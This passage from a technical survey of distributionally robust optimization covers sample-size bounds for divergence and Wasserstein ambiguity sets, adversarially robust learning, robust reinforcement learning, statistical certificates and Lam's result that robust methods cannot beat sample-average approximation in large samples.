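The generalized divergences from the duality section remove the jump at p = 0, because they let the adversary put mass on outcomes that P rules out. In a generalized total variation ball, the worst distribution takes probability τ away from the lowest losses and puts it on the highest loss M over the whole support 𝒵. The robust value is therefore

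$$\tau M+(1-\tau)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\tau},$$

where the second term is the average over the worst fraction 1 − τ of cases under P. If the bad outcome belongs to 𝒵, the robust values under P₀ and P₁ are now 0.1 and 0.1001, so missing it in the sample hardly matters. Only the CVaR term has to be estimated, which takes on the order of B²/ε² samples unless τ is close to 1. Li sketches how the same approach gives distribution-free bounds for the other divergences of this kind.

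The modeler now has to know the support and maximize the loss over it, which for a quadratic loss on a cube was the Max-Cut problem. With total variation, the modeler therefore chooses between a worst case that is easy to compute but has no distribution-free sample size, and one that needs few samples but is NP-hard to compute for some losses.

Wasserstein balls also include distributions that put probability on outcomes absent from the sample. For a convex loss on the whole space, the worst-case expected loss over a type-1 ball is the sample average plus rL(θ), where r is the ball's radius and L(θ) is the loss's Lipschitz constant. The added term does not depend on the data, so the error in estimating the robust value is the same as in estimating the ordinary mean.

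### Lower bounds when φ grows faster

For divergences such as Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared, φ(t)/t grows without limit. Li calls

$$g(x)=\frac{\varphi(x)}{x},\qquad x\ge1,$$

the growth function and writes g⁻¹(y) for the smallest ratio at which it reaches y. The proof of the lower bound again compares two distributions, with a bad outcome that has loss B and probability zero under P₀. Under P₁ its probability p is just large enough for the robust value to be at least ε. For that, some distribution in the ball must give the bad outcome a weight of ε/B. Spending half of the radius on this allows a ratio of t = g⁻¹(τB/(2ε)), so p = (ε/B)/t is enough. The other half pays for lowering the remaining weights. With at most

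$$\frac1{2p}=\frac{B}{2\varepsilon}\;g^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{\tau B}{2\varepsilon}\Big)$$

samples, every estimator is off by at least ε/2, with probability at least 1/4, under P₀ or P₁. Li also shows that the ordinary requirement of order B²/ε² still applies, so the full lower bound is of the order of the sum of the two.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, g(x) = log x − 1 + 1/x, so g⁻¹(y) grows like e^y. With B = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, g⁻¹(5) is about 400, and the bound is about 20,000 samples for a guaranteed error of ε/2 = 0.005. At ε = 0.005, g⁻¹(10) is about 60,000 and the bound is about 6 million samples. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by about 300, whereas for an ordinary mean it multiplies the number of samples by 4.

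These numbers are conservative because the proof uses only half of the radius for the bad outcome. For a worst-case probability of exactly 1%, the Kullback–Leibler constraint gives p ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so 3 million samples are too few for the same guarantee. For a chi-squared ball, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.00084, so about 600 samples are too few.

Many reference distributions require far fewer samples. Suppose the bad outcome has probability p = 10%. The Kullback–Leibler worst case is then about 25.7%, and a small error in p causes an error about 1.5 times as large in the worst case. Estimating the worst case to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 8,500 samples, compared with about 3,600 for p itself. The exponential bound comes from distributions in which a rare outcome contributes most of the robust value. A sample that doesn't contain the rare outcome can't rule out these distributions.

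### Upper bounds for the usual estimate

Li also proves that the SAA of the robust objective comes close to these lower bounds. The SAA estimate is too low on average, for the same reason that mini-batch estimates are, but the upper bounds cover both this bias and the random error. The proof has four steps.

1. **Dual.** The robust value is the minimum over λ and μ of an expectation, and the estimate is the minimum of the corresponding sample average. The best μ lies between −B and B, and the best λ is at most 2B/τ. Keeping λ above ε/(4τ) raises the minimum by at most ε/4.
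2. **Truncation.** A single observation can make the dual function very large, so Li caps every ratio t at a level L. A distribution in the ball pays at least g(L) for each unit of weight on outcomes with ratios above L, so at most τ/g(L) of its weight can be there. The cap therefore lowers the robust value by at most Bτ/g(L), which is ε/4 if L = g⁻¹(4Bτ/ε).
3. **Covering.** With the cap, the dual function is at most (3 + 2L)B in size and changes at a limited rate as λ and μ change. It is then enough to control the sampling error on a fine grid of multipliers. Hoeffding's inequality at every grid point gives a sample size of order L²B²/ε², up to logarithms.
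4. **Variance.** Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, but Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. Outcomes with ratios near L must be rare, because they use up the radius quickly. The variance at the best multipliers is therefore much smaller than L²B².

With B = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the cap is about 42 for chi-squared and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for Kullback–Leibler. For chi-squared, the variance stays bounded as ε shrinks, so the fourth step removes the factor L² and leaves the ordinary rate.

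The Cressie–Read family connects these cases. It has a parameter k, and for k > 1 its divergence function is

$$\varphi_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

At k = 2 this is half the chi-squared function used so far, and as k approaches 1 it approaches Kullback–Leibler. A smaller k penalizes large ratios less, so the ball is larger. Since g⁻¹(y) grows like y^(1/(k−1)), the lower bound grows like ε^(−k/(k−1)).

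| Ambiguity set | Growth of φ | Samples for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, Hellinger, Burg entropy, Neyman chi-squared, essential supremum | At most linear | No bound that holds for every P |
| CVaR of the worst α | Infinite above t = 1/α | B²/(αε²) |
| Chi-squared (Pearson) | Quadratic | B²/ε² |
| Cressie–Read, k > 1 | t^k | (B/ε)^max(2, k/(k−1)) |
| Kullback–Leibler | t log t | Exponential in Bτ/ε |

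The table omits logarithmic factors, and the chi-squared and Cressie–Read rows also omit the dependence on τ. Halving the error takes 4 times as many samples when k is at least 2, 8 times as many when k = 1.5, and 32 times as many when k = 1.25. For k below 1, φ grows at most linearly and no general bound exists.

The CVaR of a loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p/α when p < α, so an error in p is multiplied by 1/α. With α = 10% and p = 5%, estimating the CVaR to within 0.01 means estimating p to within 0.001, which takes about 190,000 samples at 95% confidence. Multiplying the error by 1/α would by itself increase the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/α². But the variance of the loss is at most α when p < α, which reduces the factor to the 1/α in the table.

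In the Kullback–Leibler row, the lower and upper bounds are both exponential in Bτ/ε, but the exponent is Bτ/(2ε) in the lower bound and 4Bτ/ε in the upper bound. At ε = 0.01 in the example above, the exponential factor is e⁵ (about 150) in the lower bound and e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) in the upper bound. The exact calculation for the two-outcome loss gave an exponent of about Bτ/ε, which lies between the two.

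### Choosing among many models

Li's theorems hold the decision fixed. When a method chooses θ from the data, the estimate has to be accurate for all the candidate decisions at once. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove such a result for bounded losses and Cressie–Read balls with k > 1. The worst-case loss of the decision that the SAA of the robust objective selects exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most the order of

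$$N^{-1/\max(2,\,k/(k-1))},$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the model class. If the loss is Lipschitz in d parameters from a bounded set, that factor is about √d.

They also prove that no method has a better rate in N. Their example is the loss θz, where z lies between −1 and 1 and θ between −M and M. The best decision is θ = M if the worst-case mean of z is negative, and θ = 0 if the worst-case means of z and −z are both positive. Choosing θ well therefore requires knowing the sign of a worst-case mean, which can depend on a rare outcome, so it can be as hard as estimating that mean.

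The bounds are much more useful for their rates than for their constants. For a chi-squared ball with τ = 0.1 and a fixed decision whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the explicit formula gives a sample size of about 280 million for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Estimating the ordinary mean of such a loss with the same accuracy and confidence takes fewer than 200 samples. One factor in the formula also grows without limit as τ goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes estimating an ordinary mean.

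The slow rates for k below 2 describe the hardest reference distribution at each sample size. For a fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error in the estimated θ shrinks like 1/√N for every k > 1. They assume that the loss has enough finite moments and that the dual problem is smooth with a unique, well-behaved solution. Their limit theorem also gives confidence intervals for θ. The theorem is consistent with the minimax bound because the sample size at which the limit becomes accurate depends on the distribution.

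### Classification errors

Sharper results exist when the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The worst-case error rate over a divergence ball then depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate p. For a chi-squared ball, the earlier formula (the mean plus √τ standard deviations) gives

$$p+\sqrt{\tau\,p(1-p)}$$

until it reaches 1 at p = 1/(1 + τ). With τ = 1, an ordinary error rate of 1% becomes a worst case of about 11%, and 2% becomes 16%. Since the worst-case rate never falls as p rises, a classifier with the fewest errors on the sample also has the lowest worst-case error rate around the sample. Plain SAA therefore already solves the SAA of the robust objective. This depends on the loss having only two values, so it does not extend to the smooth losses that most training methods minimize.

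The number of samples still changes, because the worst-case objective magnifies small errors. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) determines this number up to logarithmic factors for classes of finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For fixed τ > 0 and a fixed confidence level, the orders are as follows.

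| Assumption | Ordinary error | Worst case, k = 2 | Worst case, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some classifier in the class makes no errors | d/ε | d/ε² | d/ε³ |
| None | d/ε² | d/ε² | d/ε³ |

When a perfect classifier exists, robustness requires more samples because of the square root in the formula. With τ = 1, a worst-case error rate of 1% requires an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%, which takes roughly 100 times as many samples as an ordinary error rate of 1%. Without a perfect classifier, the ordinary problem needs d/ε² samples, mostly to compare classifiers with substantial error rates. In that range the square root magnifies differences only by a constant factor, so for k ≥ 2 the exponent of ε does not change. For k < 2, the magnification near zero error is strong enough to dominate the sample requirement.

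For the chi-squared case, Zhou and Liu had proved upper bounds of order d/ε⁴ without a perfect classifier and d/ε² with one, but their lower bounds were only of order d/ε² and d/ε. Aigner-Horev and colleagues closed this gap by tracking how the magnification varies with p, where the earlier analysis had used one square-root bound for every p. Their rates also return to the ordinary ones as τ goes to zero. Their proof covers every class of finite VC dimension, whereas Duchi and Namkoong's covering argument can fail for such a class.

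The rates for Kullback–Leibler balls are still unknown. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the worst-case error rate shrinks only like τ/log(1/p) as the ordinary error rate p goes to zero, and suspect that the number of samples needed may not be polynomial in 1/ε. In the earlier calculation with τ = 0.1, a worst-case error rate of 1% required an ordinary error rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

### When minimizing the empirical worst case fails

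In the cases so far, the SAA of the robust objective worked well whenever any method did. This is no longer true when the adversary may move the data points. Suppose that, as in adversarial training, the adversary may move each input to any point in its neighborhood before the classifier labels it, and the loss is 1 if any allowed move leads to a wrong label.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which minimizing this loss on the sample can fail at every sample size. Every other proper learner (one that always returns a classifier from the class) can also fail at every sample size.

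Take 3m points with disjoint neighborhoods, all with the correct label +1. Each classifier in the class labels all 3m points correctly but assigns −1 to some other point in each of m neighborhoods, so it is robust at only 2m of the points. The class contains one classifier for each choice of m neighborhoods, and no two classifiers mislabel the same point. No two points can therefore receive all four combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

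Suppose the data come uniformly from 2m of the points, chosen so that one classifier is robust at all of them. From m observations, the learner sees at most m of these points. It can pick a classifier whose weak points are all points it has not seen, so its empirical worst-case error is zero. But the learner cannot tell from the sample which of the unseen points can occur. Averaged over the possible choices of the 2m points, at least a quarter of the data will fall on a weak point of the chosen classifier. Combining these constructions for every m gives a single class on which proper learners fail at all sample sizes.

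In this example, the classifier that always answers +1 is robust at every point, but it is not in the class. The positive result of Montasser and colleagues is that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly by some learner that may return classifiers from outside the class. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates both results and notes that the number of samples this learner needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

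Over a divergence ball, the worst-case loss depends only on the classifier's ordinary error rate, and a finite VC dimension is enough to estimate that rate for all classifiers in the class at once. Under point perturbations, the loss depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the neighborhood of each point. Even if a class has a small VC dimension, its worst-case losses can have an arbitrarily large one.

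### Robust reinforcement learning

In a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set, an algorithm typically has to estimate a separate worst case for every state and action. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compare sample bounds for maximizing the long-run average reward. A bound by Yang and colleagues for total variation sets does not depend on the smallest positive transition probability, while an earlier bound for Kullback–Leibler and Cressie–Read sets, which include chi-squared, is proportional to the inverse of that probability. This fits the distinction between generalized and restricted balls, since Lu and colleagues' total variation sets allow transitions that the reference model rules out and their divergence sets do not. The comparison is only approximate because the two bounds rest on different assumptions about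 the process. Lu and colleagues' own bounds cover all of these sets under weaker assumptions, but they depend on the smallest probability even for total variation. A smallest probability of 0.001 multiplies the bound by 1,000 for estimating the best robust reward and by a million for finding a good policy.

Algorithms that learn from one observed transition at a time must also handle small-sample bias. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, report that earlier methods for Kullback–Leibler sets typically controlled this bias by drawing on the order of 1/ε transitions per state and action in every update. For small τ, they replace the worst-case future reward with its mean minus √(2τ) times its standard deviation. Running averages of the reward and its square are enough to estimate both, so each update needs only one transition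 per state and action. The algorithm converges to the solution of the approximate problem with error shrinking like 1/√N, and that solution differs from the exact robust one by an amount of order τ.

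## What a robust value guarantees about the true expected loss

A decision maker who expects future data to come from the same distribution P as the sample cares about the expected loss under P. The ambiguity set is then a ball centered on the sample, and the robust value serves as an upper bound on that expected loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this bound a certificate and define its reliability as the probability that the bound holds. A very large ball makes the certificate reliable but too high to be useful, so the aim is the lowest certificate with a chosen reliability, such as 95%.

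### Covering the true distribution

If the ambiguity set 𝒰 contains P, the highest expected loss over the set is at least the expected loss under P. This is true for every decision at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. So if 𝒰 contains P with probability at least 1 − δ, then

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,z)]\le\max_{Q\in\,\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)]\;\text{ for every }\theta\Big)\ge1-\delta.$$

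The argument makes no assumptions about the loss or the number of possible decisions, but its condition on the set is stronger than necessary. For the bound to hold at one decision, the set only has to contain a distribution under which that decision's expected loss is at least its true expected loss.

In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) simulated a newsvendor with a fixed order of 30 and demand on a grid of k values. In each repetition, Lam drew 30 demands and built a Burg entropy ball that contains the true distribution with probability 95% in large samples. The true expected loss lay between the lowest and highest expected losses over the ball in 99.6% of 1,000 repetitions with k = 5, and in all of them with k = 10, 15 or 20.

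The radius of that ball is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2N. There are k − 1 degrees of freedom because the k unknown probabilities must sum to one. But the expected loss of a fixed decision is a single number, so an interval for it needs only one degree of freedom. When k = 20, this lowers the quantile from 30.1 to 3.84 and makes the interval about 2.8 times narrower. In Lam's test, the interval with one degree of freedom had coverage between 94% and 95.5% for every k.

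The smaller ball usually does not contain the true distribution, and never does when demand is continuous. Lam's intervals still covered the true expected loss 94.5% of the time with 50 observations of continuous demand, but only 91.9% of the time with 20.

### The variance expansion

When a divergence ball is small, every ratio t of new to old weight is close to 1, where a smooth φ is nearly a parabola. All smooth divergences therefore behave like the chi-squared divergence, whose worst case is exactly the mean plus √(τ × variance) as long as no weight reaches zero. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, proved that for a radius proportional to 1/N,

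$$\max_{D_\varphi(Q)\le\tau}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\text{sample mean}+\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\varphi''(1)}\times\text{sample variance}}+\text{an error smaller than }\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

For φ(t) = (t − 1)², the factor 2/φ″(1) is 1. For Kullback–Leibler and Burg entropy it is 2, so a radius half as large has the same effect.

Suppose a decision has 100 observed losses with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.41. The usual one-sided 95% confidence bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the mean. A chi-squared ball with τ = 1.645²/100 ≈ 0.027 gives the same number:

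$$3+\sqrt{0.027\times2}\approx3.23.$$

If the losses are the values 1 to 5, each observed 20 times, the smallest ratio t is 0.77, so the formula is exact and gives 3.23. A Kullback–Leibler ball with τ = 0.0135 also gives 3.23. A chi-squared ball calibrated to contain the true distribution of the five outcomes needs τ ≈ 0.095 and gives 3.44.

Even if the two bounds are the same, Lam gives a reason to minimize the worst case over the ball rather than the mean plus 1.645 standard errors. When the loss is convex in θ, the worst case is also convex, but the standard deviation may not be.

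### The link to empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood, a statistical method that Art Owen introduced in 1988, explains why a ball that does not contain P can still give the right bound. To test a candidate value m for the true mean, it finds the weights closest to equal that give the data mean m, and rejects m if those weights are too far from equal. In the example, the smallest chi-squared divergence that moves the mean from 3 to m is (m − 3)²/2, which is at most 0.027 when m is between 2.77 and 3.23.

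The values this test does not reject are exactly those between the lowest and highest expected losses over the ball. Owen used the Burg entropy, for which 2N times the smallest divergence at the true mean approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom as N grows. This limit is the same for every P with finite variance, so the radius can be set without estimating anything about P. The interval also stays within the range of the data, so it never goes below zero when all the losses are nonnegative.

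These results are asymptotic, and the behavior at a particular sample size can be far from the limit. Suppose the loss is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, so the expected loss is 1. A sample of 100 contains no large loss about 90% of the time. Every reweighting of 100 zeros has mean zero, so a restricted divergence ball of any radius gives a bound of 0, which is below the true expected loss. The nominal 95% bound therefore holds in only about 10% of samples.

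Duchi and colleagues show that, when the data are dependent, the limit depends on the correlation between successive losses. If that correlation is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of the sample mean is three times what the ball allows for. A nominal 95% interval for the lowest achievable expected loss then contains that loss only about 74% of the time. For Markov chains, they restore the correct coverage by splitting the data into blocks and using the variation between blocks.

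### From one decision to the best decision

The value 3.23 is a valid bound for a decision fixed in advance, but DRO chooses the decision from the data. Duchi and colleagues prove that the optimal value of the robust problem is still an upper bound on the lowest achievable expected loss with probability approaching 95%, provided the best decision under P is unique. They also assume that the set of decisions is compact and that the loss is Lipschitz in θ, with a constant that may vary with z but has a finite second moment.

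Coverage can fall below 95% when the optimal decision is not unique. Suppose ten decisions are optimal under P and their losses are uncorrelated. DRO picks the decision with the lowest bound, so the robust optimal value is a valid bound only if the bounds at all ten hold. As N grows, the probability of this approaches 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising the radius from 1.645²/N to 2.57²/N restores 95%. For 100 such decisions, the radius has to be 3.28²/N.

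In the general case, where the bounds must hold at all decisions at once, Lam replaces the chi-squared quantile with the 95% quantile of the maximum, over all θ, of a squared Gaussian process. This process has the same correlations between decisions as the observed losses, so one can estimate the quantile from the data. If the losses of all decisions rise and fall together, the quantile stays near 3.84. The margin at each decision is still proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. The proof requires a set of losses simple enough for a central limit theorem to hold over all decisions together, and a Lipschitz condition like the one above is sufficient.

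### Corrections for small samples

*Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (He and Lam, 2021) computes the next terms in the expansion. For the mean of a loss, the first of these terms depends on skewness and differs between divergences. For 100 losses with mean 1, variance 1 and skewness 2, as for an exponential distribution, and a radius that corresponds to 1.645 standard errors, the robust value is about 1.165 with the chi-squared ball, 1.174 with the Kullback–Leibler ball and 1.183 with the Burg entropy ball.

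With the standard radius, the coverage of the two-sided interval is off by an amount of order 1/N. He and Lam derive a corrected radius that reduces this error to order N^(−3/2). For the mean of a loss and a Burg entropy ball, their formula multiplies τ by

$$1+\frac1N\Big(\frac{\kappa}{2}-\frac{\gamma^2}{3}\Big),$$

where γ is the skewness and κ is the average fourth power of the standardized loss. For exponential losses, γ = 2 and κ = 9, so with 20 observations the radius grows by about 16% and the interval by about 8%. For most other divergences, including chi-squared, the correction factor also depends on the confidence level.

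In tests, the correction reduced the coverage error but did not remove it. One test estimated the lowest achievable squared error of a one-parameter regression. With 30 observations, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 89.5% of the time without a correction, 90.5% with a correction estimated from the same data, and 92.2% with one computed from 5,000 extra draws. With 50 observations, the figures were 92.0%, 92.8% and 93.5%.

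### How large a Wasserstein ball has to be

A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous distribution, so covering P is a realistic goal. Kuhn and colleagues give the standard result, due to Fournier and Guillin. If P has light tails and z has d > 2 dimensions, a type-1 ball around the sample contains P with probability 1 − δ once its radius is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}\Big)^{1/d}.$$

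Halving the radius takes 2^d times as many observations, or about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions.

No proof can improve this rate. Let P be uniform on the unit cube in d dimensions, and measure distance by the largest coordinate difference. The points within s of a given observation form a cube of side 2s, so the points within s of any observation have total volume at most N(2s)^d. When s = ½(2N)^(−1/d), this bound is 1/2, so at least half of P's mass is farther than s from every observation. The distance from the sample to P is then at least s/2 = ¼(2N)^(−1/d). In ten dimensions with N = 1,000, this lower bound is 0.117 for every possible sample.

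Bounding one expected loss takes a much smaller ball. A convex loss with steepest slope L has worst case "sample average plus rL" over a type-1 ball on the whole space. On the unit cube such a loss varies by at most L, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of its sample average to

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. Setting r equal to the square root makes the robust value a valid bound for any one decision fixed in advance, in any dimension. With N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, r is 0.039. Even for a million decisions at once, dividing δ by a million raises r only to 0.092, which is still less than the 0.117 needed to cover P.

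Rui Gao's analysis, which Kuhn and colleagues summarize, uses the same approach for more general losses. It bounds the expected loss at each fixed decision with transport inequalities, then extends the bound to all decisions using a measure of the losses' complexity. The radius is of order N^(−1/2). Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick later showed that, at this rate, the robust value itself is at least the true expected loss with high probability, with no added error term. Their results also cover balls with an entropy term in the transport cost. For linear prediction models, projecting the data onto one dimension is another way to obtain the N^(−1/2) rate.

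Blanchet, Kang and Murthy justify the same rate by a Wasserstein version of empirical likelihood. They ask how far the sample has to move before the true best θ becomes optimal. When estimating a mean vector with squared loss, for example, the true best θ is the true mean, so it is optimal for any distribution with that mean. The closest such distribution shifts every sample point by the same vector, so its distance from the sample is the error of the sample mean. For the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube with N = 1,000, a ball of radius 0.026 around the sample contains this shifted distribution 95% of the time. This gives a confidence region for θ, but does not by itself make the robust value an upper bound on the expected loss.

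The rate at which the radius shrinks also determines how much the ball changes the problem. Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Blanchet and Shapiro that if the radius shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the ball's effect is negligible next to sampling error. At exactly N^(−1/2), the ball adds a bias of the same order as the sampling error. At slower rates, including N^(−1/d) for d > 2, the ball's effect dominates the sampling error.

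Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, include a distribution in the ambiguity set if its second moment is below a fixed limit and no decision's expected loss under it exceeds the sample average by more than ε. An error bound that holds for all decisions at once is enough to set ε, which is of order N^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. The approach also covers Markov data and samples with outliers, as long as a suitable error bound exists for each decision. The robust value exceeds the sample average by at most ε, so it is never looser than the error bound used to set ε.

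### The least conservative certificate for a given decay rate

The probability that the true expected loss exceeds the certificate is called the out-of-sample disappointment. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn asked which certificate is lowest if this probability must fall at least as fast as e^(−τN) for every possible P. Their answer, in the account by Kuhn and colleagues, is the worst case over a relative-entropy ball of radius τ:

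$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)]:\;\sum_j\hat p_j\log\frac{\hat p_j}{q_j}\le\tau\Big\},$$

where p̂ⱼ is the observed frequency of outcome j and qⱼ its probability under Q. This is the generalized Burg entropy ball, so Q may put probability on outcomes absent from the sample.

This follows from Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is Q, a sample of size N has frequencies close to p̂ with probability about e^(−NK), where K is the sum above. Suppose a certificate for the frequencies p̂ is lower than the expected loss under some Q with K < τ. If that Q is the true distribution, the certificate is too low with probability about e^(−NK), which exceeds the allowed e^(−τN). The certificate must therefore be at least the expected loss under every Q with K < τ, and the worst case over the ball is the lowest value that meets this requirement.

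Suppose the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and 10 of 100 observations are bad. Setting e^(−100τ) = 5% gives τ = 0.03, and the certificate is a bad-outcome probability of 18.9%. If no observations are bad, the certificate is 3%, whereas the restricted ball would give 0.

The optimality result is that, as N goes to infinity with τ fixed, this certificate is the lowest that achieves the required exponential rate among those that depend on the data only through the observed frequencies and vary continuously with them. It is not the lowest 95% bound at N = 100. If the true probability is 19%, the certificate falls below it in only about 1% of samples. The usual normal approximation would give 14.9% instead of 18.9%. The result also does not show that the chosen decision has the lowest true expected loss.

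With a fixed τ, the certificate also never converges to the true expected loss. If 10% of a million observations are bad outcomes, it is still 18.9%, although the disappointment probability is by then practically zero. Bennouna and Van Parys recover convergence by letting the disappointment probability fall more slowly than exponentially. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn extend the optimality result to parametric families and to some dependent data. How fast the chosen estimator's large errors become rare then determines the shape of the optimal ball, which need not be a relative-entropy ball.

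### Comparison with uniform bounds for SAA

Uniform convergence can bound the true expected loss without a robust value. A uniform-convergence bound limits the gap between the sample average and the expected loss over all decisions at once, so the true expected loss of the SAA decision is at most its sample average plus that limit. For 100 decisions with losses between 0 and 1 and N = 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit of 0.062 for every decision, with 95% confidence.

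Kuhn and colleagues describe how an empirical Bernstein inequality leads to a chi-squared ball instead. In Maurer and Pontil's version, the bound for each decision has a term proportional to the sample standard deviation of its loss and a fixed term of order 1/N. The chi-squared ball with τ = 0.0166 supplies the first term.

| Standard deviation of the loss | Hoeffding | Chi-squared ball | Fixed part | Bernstein total |
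|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.084 |

The variance-based bound is about half as large for the steadier decision and somewhat larger for the other one. Its fixed part protects against losses missing from the sample. In the example with a rare loss of 1,000 and 100 observations of zero, the bound is 87, while the expected loss is 1. The bound is valid but very loose, and no method can do much better without an assumption about rare losses.

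Bounds of this kind hold for any decision, so they apply to the SAA decision as well as the robust one. Sometimes the two approaches choose the same decision, as in the earlier example with absolute loss, where a type-1 Wasserstein ball adds the same constant to every decision's sample average.

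## Whether robust decisions can beat sample-average decisions

When future data come from the same distribution as the sample, regret is the measure for comparing decisions. It is the true expected loss of the chosen decision minus that of the best possible one. A decision can have a valid upper bound on its expected loss and still have high regret.

### Estimating a mean

Suppose a quantity z has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the decision θ is an estimate of its mean with loss (θ − z)². The best decision is θ = 1, and a decision θ has regret (θ − 1)². SAA returns the mean of N independent samples, whose average regret is its variance, 4/N.

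Shrinking the sample mean toward zero can lower the average regret. Multiplying it by a factor k gives

$$\frac{4k^2}{N}+(1-k)^2,$$

which is the variance plus the squared bias. The best factor is N/(N + 4), and the average regret is then 4/(N + 4). The improvement over SAA is 16/(N(N + 4)), which falls as 1/N².

| N | SAA | Best shrinkage, true mean known | Shrinkage estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
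| 10 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.422 |
| 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0385 | 0.0448 |
| 1,000 | 0.00400 | 0.00398 | 0.00405 |

The best factor depends on the unknown mean. The last column uses the sample mean instead, for normal data with a known standard deviation, and does worse than SAA at all three sample sizes. A wrong guess of the mean can increase regret further. If the true mean is 3 and someone uses the factor for a mean of 1 with ten observations, the average regret is 0.94, compared with 0.40 for SAA.

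DRO with a type-2 Wasserstein ball does not shrink the estimate. By the earlier formula for squared errors, its objective is (root-mean-square error + r)², which the sample mean minimizes for every radius r. The robust value rises with r, but the decision and its regret are the same as for SAA.

### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that a broad class of methods cannot improve on SAA in large samples. The theorem assumes that the true expected loss is smooth around the best decision θ\* and that the number of decision variables stays fixed as N grows. The method must have a setting s that gives SAA at s = 0, and s must shrink to zero as N grows. Its decision must also have the approximate form

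$$\hat\theta\approx\theta^*+\frac{Y}{\sqrt N}+sK,$$

where Y is a normal random vector with mean zero and K is the direction in which robustness moves the decision. Divergence balls fit this form with s = √τ, and type-1 Wasserstein balls fit it with s = r when the loss is convex in z. Ridge regression and similar penalties fit it too. Moment sets do not, because their decisions usually fail to converge to θ\* however much data there is.

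Near θ\* the regret is approximately quadratic, ½(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ\*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the true expected loss. If s shrinks faster than 1/√N, robustness has no effect at the leading order. If s shrinks more slowly, the bias sK is larger than the sampling error and the robust decision is worse. The remaining case is s = a/√N, where

$$N\times\text{regret}\;\approx\;\tfrac12Y^\top HY+\tfrac12a^2K^\top HK+a\,K^\top HY.$$

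The first term is the regret of SAA. The second is a positive constant, because the theorem also assumes that KᵀHK is not zero. The third averages to zero for any given value of the first, because Y and −Y are equally likely and have the same first term. Robustness therefore adds bias and spread to the regret, both of order 1/N.

In the mean example with N = 100, a method that moves every estimate up by 0.1 raises the average regret from 0.04 to 0.05 and its standard deviation from 0.057 to 0.069.

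Lam compares the whole distribution of the regret. In the limit, the average of u(N × regret) is at least as large for the robust method as for SAA, for every function u that is convex and never decreases. Setting u(x) = x compares average regrets, and setting u(x) = max(x − c, 0) compares the average amount by which N × regret exceeds a threshold c. Economists call this ordering second-order stochastic dominance, and it implies that no risk-averse decision maker who wants low regret would prefer the robust method in this limit.

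The radius that suits a confidence bound falls in the harmful case. For the newsvendor with demand spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best order is 75, and the average regret of SAA is about 37.5/N. Near the best order, the standard deviation of the loss rises by about 1.13 for each extra paper ordered, and the second derivative of the expected loss is 0.04. A chi-squared ball therefore lowers the order by about √τ × 1.13/0.04, or 28√τ. With τ = 1.645²/N and N = 100, the order falls by 4.7 papers, and the average regret rises from about 0.38 to 0.81. Both regrets are below 1% of the best profit of 112.5, but the robust decision's regret is more than twice that of SAA.

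The theorem allows gains smaller than order 1/N, such as the gain of 0.0015 from the best shrinkage at N = 100. Lam argues that these gains are negligible compared with the random variation in the regret. In this example, shrinking typically raises or lowers the regret on a given sample by about 0.015, ten times the average gain. In about 54% of samples, the shrunken estimate is farther from the true mean than the sample mean is. Shrinking still gives a small average gain over many such decisions.

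### Expected losses with a kink

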